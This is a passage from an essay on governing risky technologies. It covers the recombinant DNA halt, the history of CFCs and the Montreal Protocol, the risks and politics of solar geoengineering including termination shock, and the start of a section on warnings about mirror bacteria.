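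In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, so few people had to agree. These laboratories depended on the same public funders, and a scientist who defied the agreement risked losing grants and reputation. Researchers often had to ask one another for materials, which is how Berg found out what others were planning. The bird flu researchers were also a small group, which helps to explain why they could stop voluntarily. The later American halts relied on control of federal money, so they could not stop work that foreign governments or private donors paid for.

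The halt's short duration and clear conditions for ending also helped. Scientists could end it sooner by studying the hazards and developing safer bacteria. In contrast, a tuberculosis researcher whose project stopped in 2025 has to wait for officials to write guidance, and her experiments can't speed that up. The early restrictions on recombinant DNA also did not affect most of biology, so few people had much to gain by breaking them.

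The biggest difference is whether the experiment still works with a weakened organism. A biologist who wants bacteria to copy a frog gene can use a strain that dies outside the laboratory, because the bacterium is only a tool. But testing whether bird flu could spread between mammals requires a virus that can spread. Weakening it enough to make an escape harmless would usually defeat the purpose, so safety depends on physical barriers and the people working behind them.

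More research is also less likely to settle the dispute over enhanced pathogens. The experts at Falmouth could agree about K-12 because decades of work had made it one of the best understood organisms in biology. The two sides in the pathogen dispute disagree about how often laboratories have accidents and how much the experiments help to prevent pandemics. Accident records can help answer the first question, but a successful experiment in making a virus more contagious does not show that the knowledge was worth the risk.

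## Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had been sold for more than forty years before anyone suggested that they could destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Biologists, by contrast, paused to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA when it was two years old. By 1972 factories were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main CFCs. Governments still phased them out, and the ozone layer is recovering. Of the eight cases, this one best supports governing a technology after deployment.

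### A chemical that passed every test

Early household refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, all of them poisonous, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, and his colleagues found that CFCs would do the same job. Two years later he inhaled some in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it, which showed that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam.

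Midgley was right about toxicity. CFCs react with almost nothing, which makes them safe to breathe in small amounts but also means that nothing near the ground destroys them. They don't dissolve in rain, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere passes through them. They damage ozone more than 20 kilometres up, so no test on animals could have revealed the harm. Even a regulator who put the burden of proof on the manufacturer would probably have approved CFCs in 1930, and might well have banned ammonia because it is toxic.

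In the early 1970s the British chemist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air far from any factory. He and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that the gases presented "no conceivable hazard".

### The supersonic aircraft

Atmospheric chemists were already arguing by then about whether supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. The United States, the Soviet Union, and Britain and France together were still developing these aircraft, which would fly in the stratosphere, where most ozone is. In 1970 Paul Crutzen, who later worked on nuclear winter, showed that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone without being used up. Jet engines and nuclear explosions both produce these gases. The next year Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, calculated that the exhaust from 500 supersonic aircraft might halve the ozone layer.

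Congress had stopped funding the American aircraft five months before Johnston's paper appeared, mainly because of the plane's cost and noise, so the ozone warning had little to do with the decision. It is also unclear how much damage a large fleet would have done. As chemists measured the reactions more accurately, the predicted ozone loss shrank, and for a while in the late 1970s some models showed the aircraft slightly increasing ozone. Only 14 Concordes ever carried paying passengers, too few to test these predictions.

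The dispute led the American government to pay for a three-year study of the stratosphere, and by 1974 there were models of ozone chemistry and people who knew how to use them.

### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's measurements and wondered where the CFCs eventually went. He and Mario Molina, a young researcher in his laboratory, published their answer in June 1974. The molecules last for 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom, which attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

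Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. In the second, it passes that atom to a free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone. This leaves two molecules of ordinary oxygen and a free chlorine atom, which can repeat the cycle. By a common estimate, one chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere in an inactive form. At that rate, a kilogram of CFC-12, a common refrigerant with two chlorine atoms per molecule, could destroy about eight tonnes of ozone. Sunlight constantly makes more ozone, so the layer thins without disappearing.

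Molina and Rowland calculated that, at 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release chlorine atoms about as fast as aircraft would release nitrogen oxide molecules in the calculations that predicted a 6 per cent loss of ozone. The air then contained only about five years' worth of CFC production. Even if production stopped growing, concentrations would rise to between 10 and 30 times that level.

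They also pointed out that the gas takes years to rise, so any ozone loss would keep getting worse for some time after people stopped releasing it. Waiting to see the damage before acting would therefore lead to more of it.

### What governments did on theory alone

The National Academy of Sciences supported the main argument in 1976. In 1977 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency power to regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps, and all four countries acted before anyone had detected any loss of ozone.

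The ban on CFCs in spray cans was a precaution, but an easy one. Other propellants were available and often cheaper, and many Americans had already stopped buying the sprays. Refrigerators, air conditioners and foams were harder to change, so governments mostly did not restrict CFCs in them. World production of CFCs fell for a few years and then rose again.

Meanwhile, the danger seemed to be shrinking. The academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7 per cent in 1976 to 16.5 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980.

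International talks stalled because each side proposed what it had already done or could easily do. The United States and its allies wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays. The European Community, whose companies had plenty of unused production capacity, wanted a limit on capacity. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

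### The hole that the models had missed

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. Models had predicted a loss of a few per cent over many decades, and none had predicted a hole over Antarctica every spring.

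The models covered only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland had warned in 1974 that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on particles in the stratosphere, and those reactions turned out to cause the ozone loss over Antarctica. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office for the ozone treaties, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica in winter, and thin clouds form in it. Elsewhere most of the chlorine is in compounds that do not attack ozone, but on the cloud particles these compounds turn into forms that sunlight easily breaks apart when it returns in spring.

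The main ozone-destroying reaction over Antarctica begins when two ClO molecules meet, so doubling the amount of ClO makes the reaction about four times as fast. This helps explain how a steady rise in chlorine could open a hole within a few years.

### Montreal and after

On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, with a ten-year delay for developing countries. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) presents the agreement as a response to Antarctic ozone losses linked to CFCs. The losses were reported before the agreement, but the link was still in dispute, and some scientists blamed changes in the winds or the sun. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their discussions and relied on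 predictions of global ozone loss. The strongest evidence for the link came from research flights over Antarctica, which found that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose sharply. Those flights were still under way when the delegates signed.

| Decision | What scientists knew at the time | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| American spray-can ban, 1978 | CFCs were building up in the air, but nobody had detected ozone loss | Theory |
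| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Models predicted a small loss, and the hole was still unpublished | Theory |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | The hole was real, but its cause was in dispute | Theory, made more urgent by unexplained damage |
| Full phase-out, agreed in 1990 and brought forward in 1992 | CFCs caused the hole, and ozone was also thinning over northern countries | Observed damage |

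In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The 1990 agreement required rich countries to end CFC production by 2000, and the 1992 agreement moved the deadline to 1996. These later decisions mattered most, because the cuts agreed in Montreal would only have slowed the rise in chlorine. Countries started the treaty on the basis of theory, but agreed to cuts strong enough to solve the problem only after the losses were reported.

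### The world avoided

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published a simulation of a world that never regulated CFCs and similar chemicals, and where production grew by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. In the 2050s the ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed, through the same cloud chemistry that causes the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

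The simulation's assumed growth rate was modest, given that American production had grown by 8.7 per cent a year in the 1960s, doubling about every eight years. It is less realistic to assume that nobody would have reacted for decades as more and more ultraviolet light reached the ground. The simulation shows how dangerous the chemicals were, but it probably overstates what the Montreal Protocol itself prevented, since some later agreement would have been likely. Nielsen classes CFCs as "serious, but not civilization-threatening", which fairly describes what happened but is much less clearly true of a world with a third of its ozone.

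The last complete official assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

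The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributed to an unusually strong polar vortex. It averaged 25 million square kilometres, and Newman estimated that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

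### Why acting late was enough

The damage built up slowly. Eleven years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the report of the hole, and the worst losses were over a continent where almost nobody lives. Ozone also forms again naturally once the chlorine has gone, although the layer over Antarctica is not expected to recover until almost eighty years after the Montreal Protocol.

CFCs were also easier to replace than the Collingridge dilemma would predict for such an entrenched technology. People wanted cold food and did not care which gas provided it, whereas governments pursuing the hydrogen bomb wanted the dangerous technology itself. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes.

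The treaty gave countries good reasons to join. Members could not trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Developing countries received more time to comply and, from 1990, money from a Multilateral Fund. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund's next three years, almost half of it unspent money from earlier years.

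Most importantly, the Montreal Protocol was easy to revise. Members can bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change then binds all members without a new round of ratification. Negotiators could therefore start with cuts that were too small and strengthen them as evidence came in. This is a good example of trend-following regulation, and it worked because members strengthened the treaty faster than the harm grew.

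The Montreal Protocol still needs repeated correction. The first substitutes, HCFCs, also damage ozone, though less. Their successors, HFCs, do not, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so the members agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut HFCs too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that these cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

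Another problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5 per cent escaped. The researchers estimate that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years.

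Scientists can discover such mistakes only if someone measures the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China because South Korea and Japan happened to have monitoring stations nearby. Large parts of the world have none. At the same November 2026 meeting, governments failed to agree on how to run new stations.

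### How much of it was luck

Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, concluded in his Nobel lecture that "mankind has been extremely lucky". He believed that if the chemical industry had built its products around bromine instead of chlorine, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Atom for atom, bromine is about 50 times as effective as chlorine at destroying ozone, and it does not need the extreme cold of the Antarctic to do so.

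A rough calculation supports him. The CFC measurements that Molina and Rowland used imply about 0.4 parts per billion of chlorine in the air of the early 1970s. The same number of bromine atoms would have done as much damage as about 19 parts per billion of chlorine, almost five times the highest level the stratosphere has reached. This estimate is too pessimistic, because many bromine compounds break down before they reach the stratosphere, but even a fifth of the amount would have matched the worst years of the real ozone hole. Manufacturers chose chlorine because it was cheaper and it worked, not to protect the ozone layer.

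The discovery was also partly luck. Lovelock built his detector and measured CFCs largely out of curiosity, Rowland happened to hear about the result, and the dispute over supersonic aircraft had just produced the models he and Molina needed. If the warning had come eight years later and production had kept growing at its 1960s rate, factories would have been making twice as much CFC by then.

Scientists kept taking measurements and governments built a treaty they could tighten, but they were lucky to have time to do so. They had it because chlorine is a fairly weak destroyer of ozone outside the polar regions, which nobody knew when CFCs went on sale.

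Chemists could have found the danger earlier without knowing any ozone chemistry. By the 1950s, they could have observed that factories were releasing large quantities of a gas that nothing in the lower atmosphere seemed to remove, and asked where it would end up. The same question would have raised false alarms about some harmless gases. Asking it would have taken very little effort, but no law or company rule required anyone to do so.

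## Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

Solar geoengineering would deliberately change the upper atmosphere, which the makers of CFCs changed by accident, to reflect a little sunlight back into space and offset global warming. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it became prominent only after Paul Crutzen, the ozone chemist, called for research on it in 2006, according to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*. Nobody has yet tried it on a scale that would affect the climate.

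The best-understood method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres above the tropics or subtropics, where it would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid. Winds would spread the droplets around the world, and they would stay up for a year or two. They would cool the ground by reflecting sunlight, whereas soot from a nuclear war would absorb it.

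Large volcanic eruptions cool the world for a few years in the same way. To cool it by about 1°C, aircraft would have to release roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991, according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Estimates of the amount needed differ by more than a factor of two.

The droplets would only mask the warming. Carbon dioxide would keep acidifying the oceans, average rainfall would be lower, and the droplets would speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. Injecting them in only one hemisphere could shift rainfall across the tropics.

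### Why one country could start it

SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, from a website that explains the subject to the public, compares three scales of use.

| Scale | Sulphur dioxide | What it would take | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stunt with no effect on the climate | About 5 tonnes, once | A modified business jet, available today | About $30 million |
| Arctic injections that cool the world by 0.1°C | 2 million tonnes a year | Modified airliners and at least ten years of preparation | Billions of dollars a year |
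| Worldwide injections that cool it by 1°C | 10 to 12 million tonnes a year | Hundreds of new aircraft and at least twenty years | Tens of billions of dollars a year |

A programme that grew slowly would be cheaper at first. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs* (Smith and Wagner, 2018) estimated an average cost of $2.25 billion a year over the first 15 years. At the paper's price of about $1,500 a tonne, that would cover an average of 1.5 million tonnes a year, while 12 million tonnes would cost $18 billion.

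A large economy could easily afford to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, so the country that wants the most cooling could pay for it alone and impose it on everyone else. Economists call this "free driving", the reverse of the usual problem with public goods, in which countries leave others to pay.

Few countries could, in practice, cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the stratosphere. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) examined a programme to cool the world by 1°C by 2050, though they do not consider such a programme sensible. The aircraft it would need do not exist yet, and only about ten states have aerospace companies that could build them. Of these, only the United States and China could go ahead against strong opposition. Horton and colleagues think nobody can know in advance whether either country could stop the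 other.

### Termination shock

The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If the injections stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming the droplets had masked would return quickly, which scientists call termination shock.

*Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (McCusker et al., 2014) used a climate model to simulate an abrupt end to sunlight reflection. In the simulation, injections of reflective particles began in 2035 and stopped after 25 years, while emissions stayed very high throughout. Over the next 20 years the world warmed by 1.16°C per decade, about six times the rate observed since 1975. Farmers, forests and wildlife would have had very little time to adapt.

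That rate comes from a pessimistic emissions scenario, and McCusker and colleagues found that the speed of the rebound depends mainly on greenhouse gas levels. The University of Exeter's summary of the Royal Society's review gives a rise of 1 to 2°C within a couple of decades, compared with about 2.3°C over 20 years in the simulation.

The danger also depends on how much warming the injections hide. Parker and Irvine (2018) calculate in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that about half of the hidden warming would return within ten years of stopping. Stopping injections that cool the planet by 0.4°C would therefore add about 0.2°C in the first decade, close to the recent rate of warming, while stopping injections that cool it by 2°C would add about 1°C. Operators could avoid the shock by winding the programme down gradually, but at 0.2°C per decade this would take 50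 years for each degree of cooling.

This makes the programme irreversible in an unusual way. The operators could ground the aircraft in a day, and most of the droplets would be gone within two years. But if the programme were large and emissions had continued, stopping it might itself cause a catastrophe. Each year of injections on top of rising emissions makes stopping more dangerous. The Royal Society warns that even a temporary programme, meant to hold warming at 1.5°C until emissions fall, might have to run for more than a century.

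People might also pass the point of safe return before they knew how the injections were affecting their own region. The Royal Society describes four simulations in which injections begin in 2035 and hold global warming at 1.5°C. The simulations differ only in natural weather variability. Over the following decade, Beijing's temperature rises in two of them and levels off or falls in the other two. In the rapid programme that Horton and colleagues examined, cooling would increase by about 0.5°C per decade, reaching 0.4°C after only eight years.

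### Four routes to catastrophe

Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, asked how stratospheric injections could contribute to a global catastrophe and identified four routes.

| Route | Example | Tang and Kemp's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ecological harm | Injections push the climate past an unforeseen tipping point | Highly unlikely, with no known mechanism, but impossible to rule out |
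| Interaction with other disasters | A nuclear war or an extreme solar storm halts the injections | Plausible, and likely to make the original disaster much worse |
| Systemic stress | Changes in harvests, disease or politics spread from country to country | Apparently modest, but hardly studied |
| Latent risk | A hidden danger of rapid warming waits for any shock large enough to end the programme | The greatest concern, though only for large programmes |

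A nuclear war would combine these routes. Its smoke would cool a planet that the injections had already cooled. Later, as the smoke cleared and nobody resumed the injections, the warming that the droplets had masked would return. Survivors would face extreme cold and then extreme heat. Tang and Kemp found no study that had modelled the smoke and the injections together.

They think injections would be unlikely to *cause* another disaster, unless a dispute over them led to war between great powers. The evidence on harvests is mixed. For example, some models show higher maize yields in China, and others show lower groundnut yields in India.

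Parker and Irvine are much less worried about termination shock. About 92 per cent of the droplets would still be in the air a month after the last flight, and about half after eight months. The oceans also warm slowly, so operators would have several months to resume flights before temperatures rose noticeably. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* cites a study in which a large programme lost only a fifth of its cooling when it was interrupted for a year, and the cooling soon recovered. Spare aircraft at scattered bases would protect the programme against terrorists and local disasters. No country could end the programme alone if several were each able to keep it going.

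Tang and Kemp reply that this assumes governments would act sensibly in a crisis. They point to Covid-19, when governments produced too few vaccine doses even though an extra three billion would have brought benefits worth $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion. A disaster is also more likely to strike during a programme that lasts many decades. In one model they cite, the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in a century would be about 60 per cent. Their estimates of the chance of an extreme solar storm over roughly a decade range from 0.46 to 20.3 per cent, which is too wide a range to be much use.

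The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Parker and Irvine say a well-designed system could survive "all but the most extreme catastrophes", and Tang and Kemp agree that only a global calamity could halt a large programme for years. They differ over how likely such a calamity is and whether governments would build the backups. Both papers imply that a small programme would be much safer than a large one, but Tang and Kemp doubt that it would stay small, because politicians would be most tempted to use it when warming was already extreme.

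### Attempts at early restriction

No binding treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering. A 1977 convention forbids changing the environment for hostile purposes but would not cover an attempt to limit climate change. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a non-binding decision that called on countries to prohibit geoengineering that might harm biodiversity until there was a better scientific case for it. They exempted small studies in controlled settings.

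Governments have since failed to agree even to study the subject together. In 2019 Switzerland and other countries asked the United Nations Environment Assembly to commission a review of the technology, but the proposal failed. Another attempt in 2024 broke down over how to frame the review and what it should cover. Some countries wanted a "non-use agreement" instead, following a campaign by academics to prohibit deployment, outdoor experiments and public funding for research.

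Opponents have had more success against individual experiments. Researchers at Harvard planned to release a little chalk dust from a balloon in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they called off a flight over northern Sweden, meant only to test the equipment, after the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. The dust would have had no effect on the climate, so the dispute was about where the research might lead and who should have a say in it.

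Politicians in 37 US states have proposed bans on solar geoengineering since 2023, according to SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US*. Counts of enacted bans vary. The Royal Society reported four in October 2025, and the newsletter Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) reported three the following July. Poulin, in *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, names only Tennessee and Florida. The counts probably differ because some laws ban "weather modification", a separate practice that people often confuse with solar geoengineering.

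The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* argues that false beliefs, not evidence, have shaped many of these bills. A state ban can stop a local experiment but not the effects of injections elsewhere, so droplets released by another country would still reflect sunlight over Tennessee.

### New money in 2025 and 2026

Research funding nearly tripled in 2025, according to *Geoengineering the stratosphere* by Geoengineering Monitor, a group that campaigns against the technology. Most of the increase was public money. The largest share came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, which committed £57 million. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that the money will pay for 26 projects between 2026 and 2029, including computer modelling, work on ethics and a few small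 outdoor experiments.

ARIA (2026) said in April that it had not yet confirmed a site for any outdoor experiment in Britain. Before any experiment, the researchers must consult local people, who can ask for changes, and publish an independent assessment of the environmental and legal issues. An oversight committee then examines the plan, and ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision. These conditions are strict for experiments that release very little material, but they do not determine what happens after a successful one.

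Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company, is developing a reflective particle to use instead of sulphur. It raised $60 million in October 2025 (Meyer, 2025, *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*). Its chief executive said that it would not deploy the technology until governments authorised it. By the end of the year, the company had raised $75 million in total and planned airborne experiments for April 2026 (*Solar Geoengineering in 2025*). It published its own rules of conduct in April 2026 and revealed the particle in May.

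Opposition also grew. In May 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme stated in the title of a working paper that the evidence "does not support [solar radiation modification] as a viable climate solution". CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026) reports that in June four prominent climate scientists warned in the Guardian that a programme, once started, could not safely be stopped for a century or more. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind.

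### Whether research makes use more likely

Many opponents accept that a small experiment is physically harmless but worry about what such experiments "will lead to next and next and next", as Katharine Ricke, a climate scientist who studies geoengineering, put it in Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024). They also fear that the prospect of a cheap remedy will weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that the fossil fuel industry will encourage this.

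There is some evidence of momentum towards deployment. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out a sequence from desk studies through small outdoor experiments to worldwide tests, ending with "monitored cooling". The stages before cooling would cost between about $370 million and $1.4 billion. The work could stop at gates between stages, but by the later gates many scientists and engineers would depend on the programme for their jobs. Stardust's investors also need a customer, and the obvious customers are governments that decide to cool the planet.

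In the twenty years since Crutzen's paper, however, research has not led any country to begin solar geoengineering, and critics have stopped several experiments. That may be a poor guide to the future, because large public grants and private investors are recent. The effect of research on emissions is harder to establish, because surveys can show how people react when they hear about solar geoengineering, but not what governments would have done without it. The Royal Society expects current policies to lead to a peak warming of about 3.1°C this century. For most of those twenty years, research on solar geoengineering was too small and obscure to explain much of the failure to cut emissions further.

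Supporters of research start from the same 3.1°C of warming. Doing nothing also carries a risk of catastrophe, so a precautionary rule that considered only the dangers of geoengineering would be open to Sunstein's objection. The Royal Society says governments may one day see the technology as "the less bad of two bad options". If they had banned research, they would have to choose without knowing how much material to inject, where to inject it, or what the side effects would be. Small experiments could help at little physical risk, since they release kilograms of material, whereas a large volcanic eruption releases millions of tonnes.

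The evidence that injections would lower the average temperature is strong, because it comes from volcanic eruptions as well as models. Evidence about regional rainfall is much weaker, and small experiments would do little to improve it. Reflective estimates that such experiments would reduce the uncertainty about cooling by about a quarter. Learning how one region's climate responds could take decades of actual use, so some of the ignorance that supporters fear would remain however much research was done before deployment.

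The possibility of an emergency is also a weaker reason to start research now than it may seem. If a worldwide fleet takes at least twenty years to build, no government could build one in time to respond to a sudden crisis. Reflective's three stages before cooling would take 10 to 22 years if they ran one after another, so much of the research could happen while the aircraft were under construction. The case for starting now is stronger for Arctic injections, which might begin after ten years with modified airliners.

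Two expert groups have proposed a compromise. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, mostly former government ministers, recommended a moratorium on deployment and on large experiments that might cause significant cross-border harm. It also called for more research and would allow small outdoor experiments. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers gave similar advice in 2024.

Countries would give up very little today by agreeing to a moratorium on deployment, since nobody has the aircraft. A moratorium would also be fairly easy to monitor. Smith and Wagner calculate that a programme would need about 4,000 flights in its first year, rising by about 4,000 each year, which no country could hide. Enforcement would be difficult because, if Horton and colleagues are right, no one could be sure of stopping the United States or China, though those two could stop almost any other country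 from starting.

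## Mirror bacteria

Nobody yet knows how to build a mirror bacterium, and some of the scientists best placed to try want to prevent it. In December 2024, 38 researchers in nine countries warned in *Science* that such an organism might infect people, animals and plants worldwide, and that their natural defences might not stop it. Two of them wrote in *Think Global Health* that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. The warning came at least ten years before anyone was likely to be able to make the organism, whereas the Berg letter of 1974 halted experiments that a few laboratories could already do.

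### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules are chiral, meaning they exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. The World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that living things almost always use left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. Biological molecules work by fitting together, and a mirror-image molecule fits ordinary ones poorly.

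A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. It would live as an ordinary bacterium does if its food was also reversed or had no handedness. Evolution changes organisms a little at a time and could not reverse everything at once, so a mirror bacterium could come only from a laboratory. This makes the risk new in kind, because past epidemics and laboratory accidents all involved organisms that immune systems had evolved to fight.

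Chemists can already make large mirror proteins and fairly long strands of mirror DNA, and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reports that researchers in China have made mirror enzymes that assemble mirror DNA and RNA. These molecules cannot reproduce, and drugs made from them could last longer because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down.

### From a promising idea to a warning

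The biologist George Church and the writer Ed Regis promoted mirror life in their book *Regenesis*. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, they thought industry could use it safely because it would neither affect other organisms nor catch their infections. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told the New York Times that a mirror cell would have been "a second tree of life" (Zimmer 2024).

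Kevin Esvelt, who studies the risks of biotechnology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to worry as mirror bacteria became more feasible, and took his concerns to Open Philanthropy, which funds research on catastrophic risks. The review that followed brought together immunologists, ecologists and people who had hoped to build a mirror cell. Church was among those who signed the resulting article, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in which they acknowledge that most of them were sceptical of the concerns at first.

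The enthusiasts were right that a mirror bacterium would hardly interact with ordinary life, but they thought mainly about the advantages of this in a factory, where resistance to viruses is useful. The same isolation could also mean that nothing kills the bacterium in a lung or a field.

### What experiments show and what the scientists infer

| Step in the argument | Evidence from experiment or observation | What Adamala and colleagues infer |
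|---|---|---|
| It could feed itself outside the laboratory | Many ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, which also occur in soil, water and living bodies | A mirror version would find enough to eat |
| Its natural enemies would fail | Viruses, predators and natural antibiotics mostly rely on molecules fitting together | Viruses could not infect it, and many predators and antibiotics might not harm it |
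| Immune systems would respond weakly | Mirror proteins resist being cut up for the immune system to recognise, and do not reliably trigger antibodies | A living mirror bacterium would escape many defences too |
| It would cause fatal infections | Ordinary bacteria often slip through the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them | Without that clearance they would multiply, perhaps fatally, in many species |
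| It would spread worldwide | Some invasive species spread quickly where they have few predators | It would persist, evolve and infect people, animals and plants again and again |

The evidence is strongest for single molecules and weakest for whole ecosystems. Nobody has observed how an immune system responds to a living mirror bacterium, and scientists know less about the defences of plants and invertebrates than about those of vertebrates. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out the worst case, but they do not estimate its probability.

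Doubts about the separate steps do not make the danger negligible. Suppose a mirror bacterium has escaped, and that finding food, surviving its enemies, evading immune systems and spreading worldwide each have a 50 per cent chance. If the four steps are independent, the chance of all of them happening is about 6 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the steps are probably not independent. Viruses and immune systems would fail to stop it for the same reason, so if one failed, the other would be more likely to fail too, and the combined chance would be higher.

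Researchers can test parts of the argument without making the organism. *Microbial Primer*, a short scientific introduction to the subject, points out that an ordinary bacterium living on mirror nutrients faces the same mismatch as a mirror bacterium living on ordinary ones, so the growth of the first helps to show how the second would fare. A pause could therefore produce useful evidence. This is a big advantage over motor cars or solar geoengineering, where much of the harm could become visible only through use.

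### How far off it is

Adamala and colleagues think the ability to create mirror life is probably at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research institute RAND in November 2026 (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues), still gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

Estimates of the cost differ more. The technical report published with the *Science* article said that success within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which lasted some 13 years and cost almost $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. James Smith, another signatory, has since put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. That is roughly an eighth to a quarter as much. Both estimates may be right, since a slower programme could rely on advances that others had paid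 for. In that case the cost will keep falling even if nobody works on mirror life, because researchers have good reasons to build ordinary cells from non-living parts and to make mirror molecules.

### What the scientists recommended

Adamala and colleagues recommended that research aimed at creating a mirror organism be banned and that funders publicly refuse to pay for it. This is a strong form of the precautionary principle, because the ban would remain unless "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

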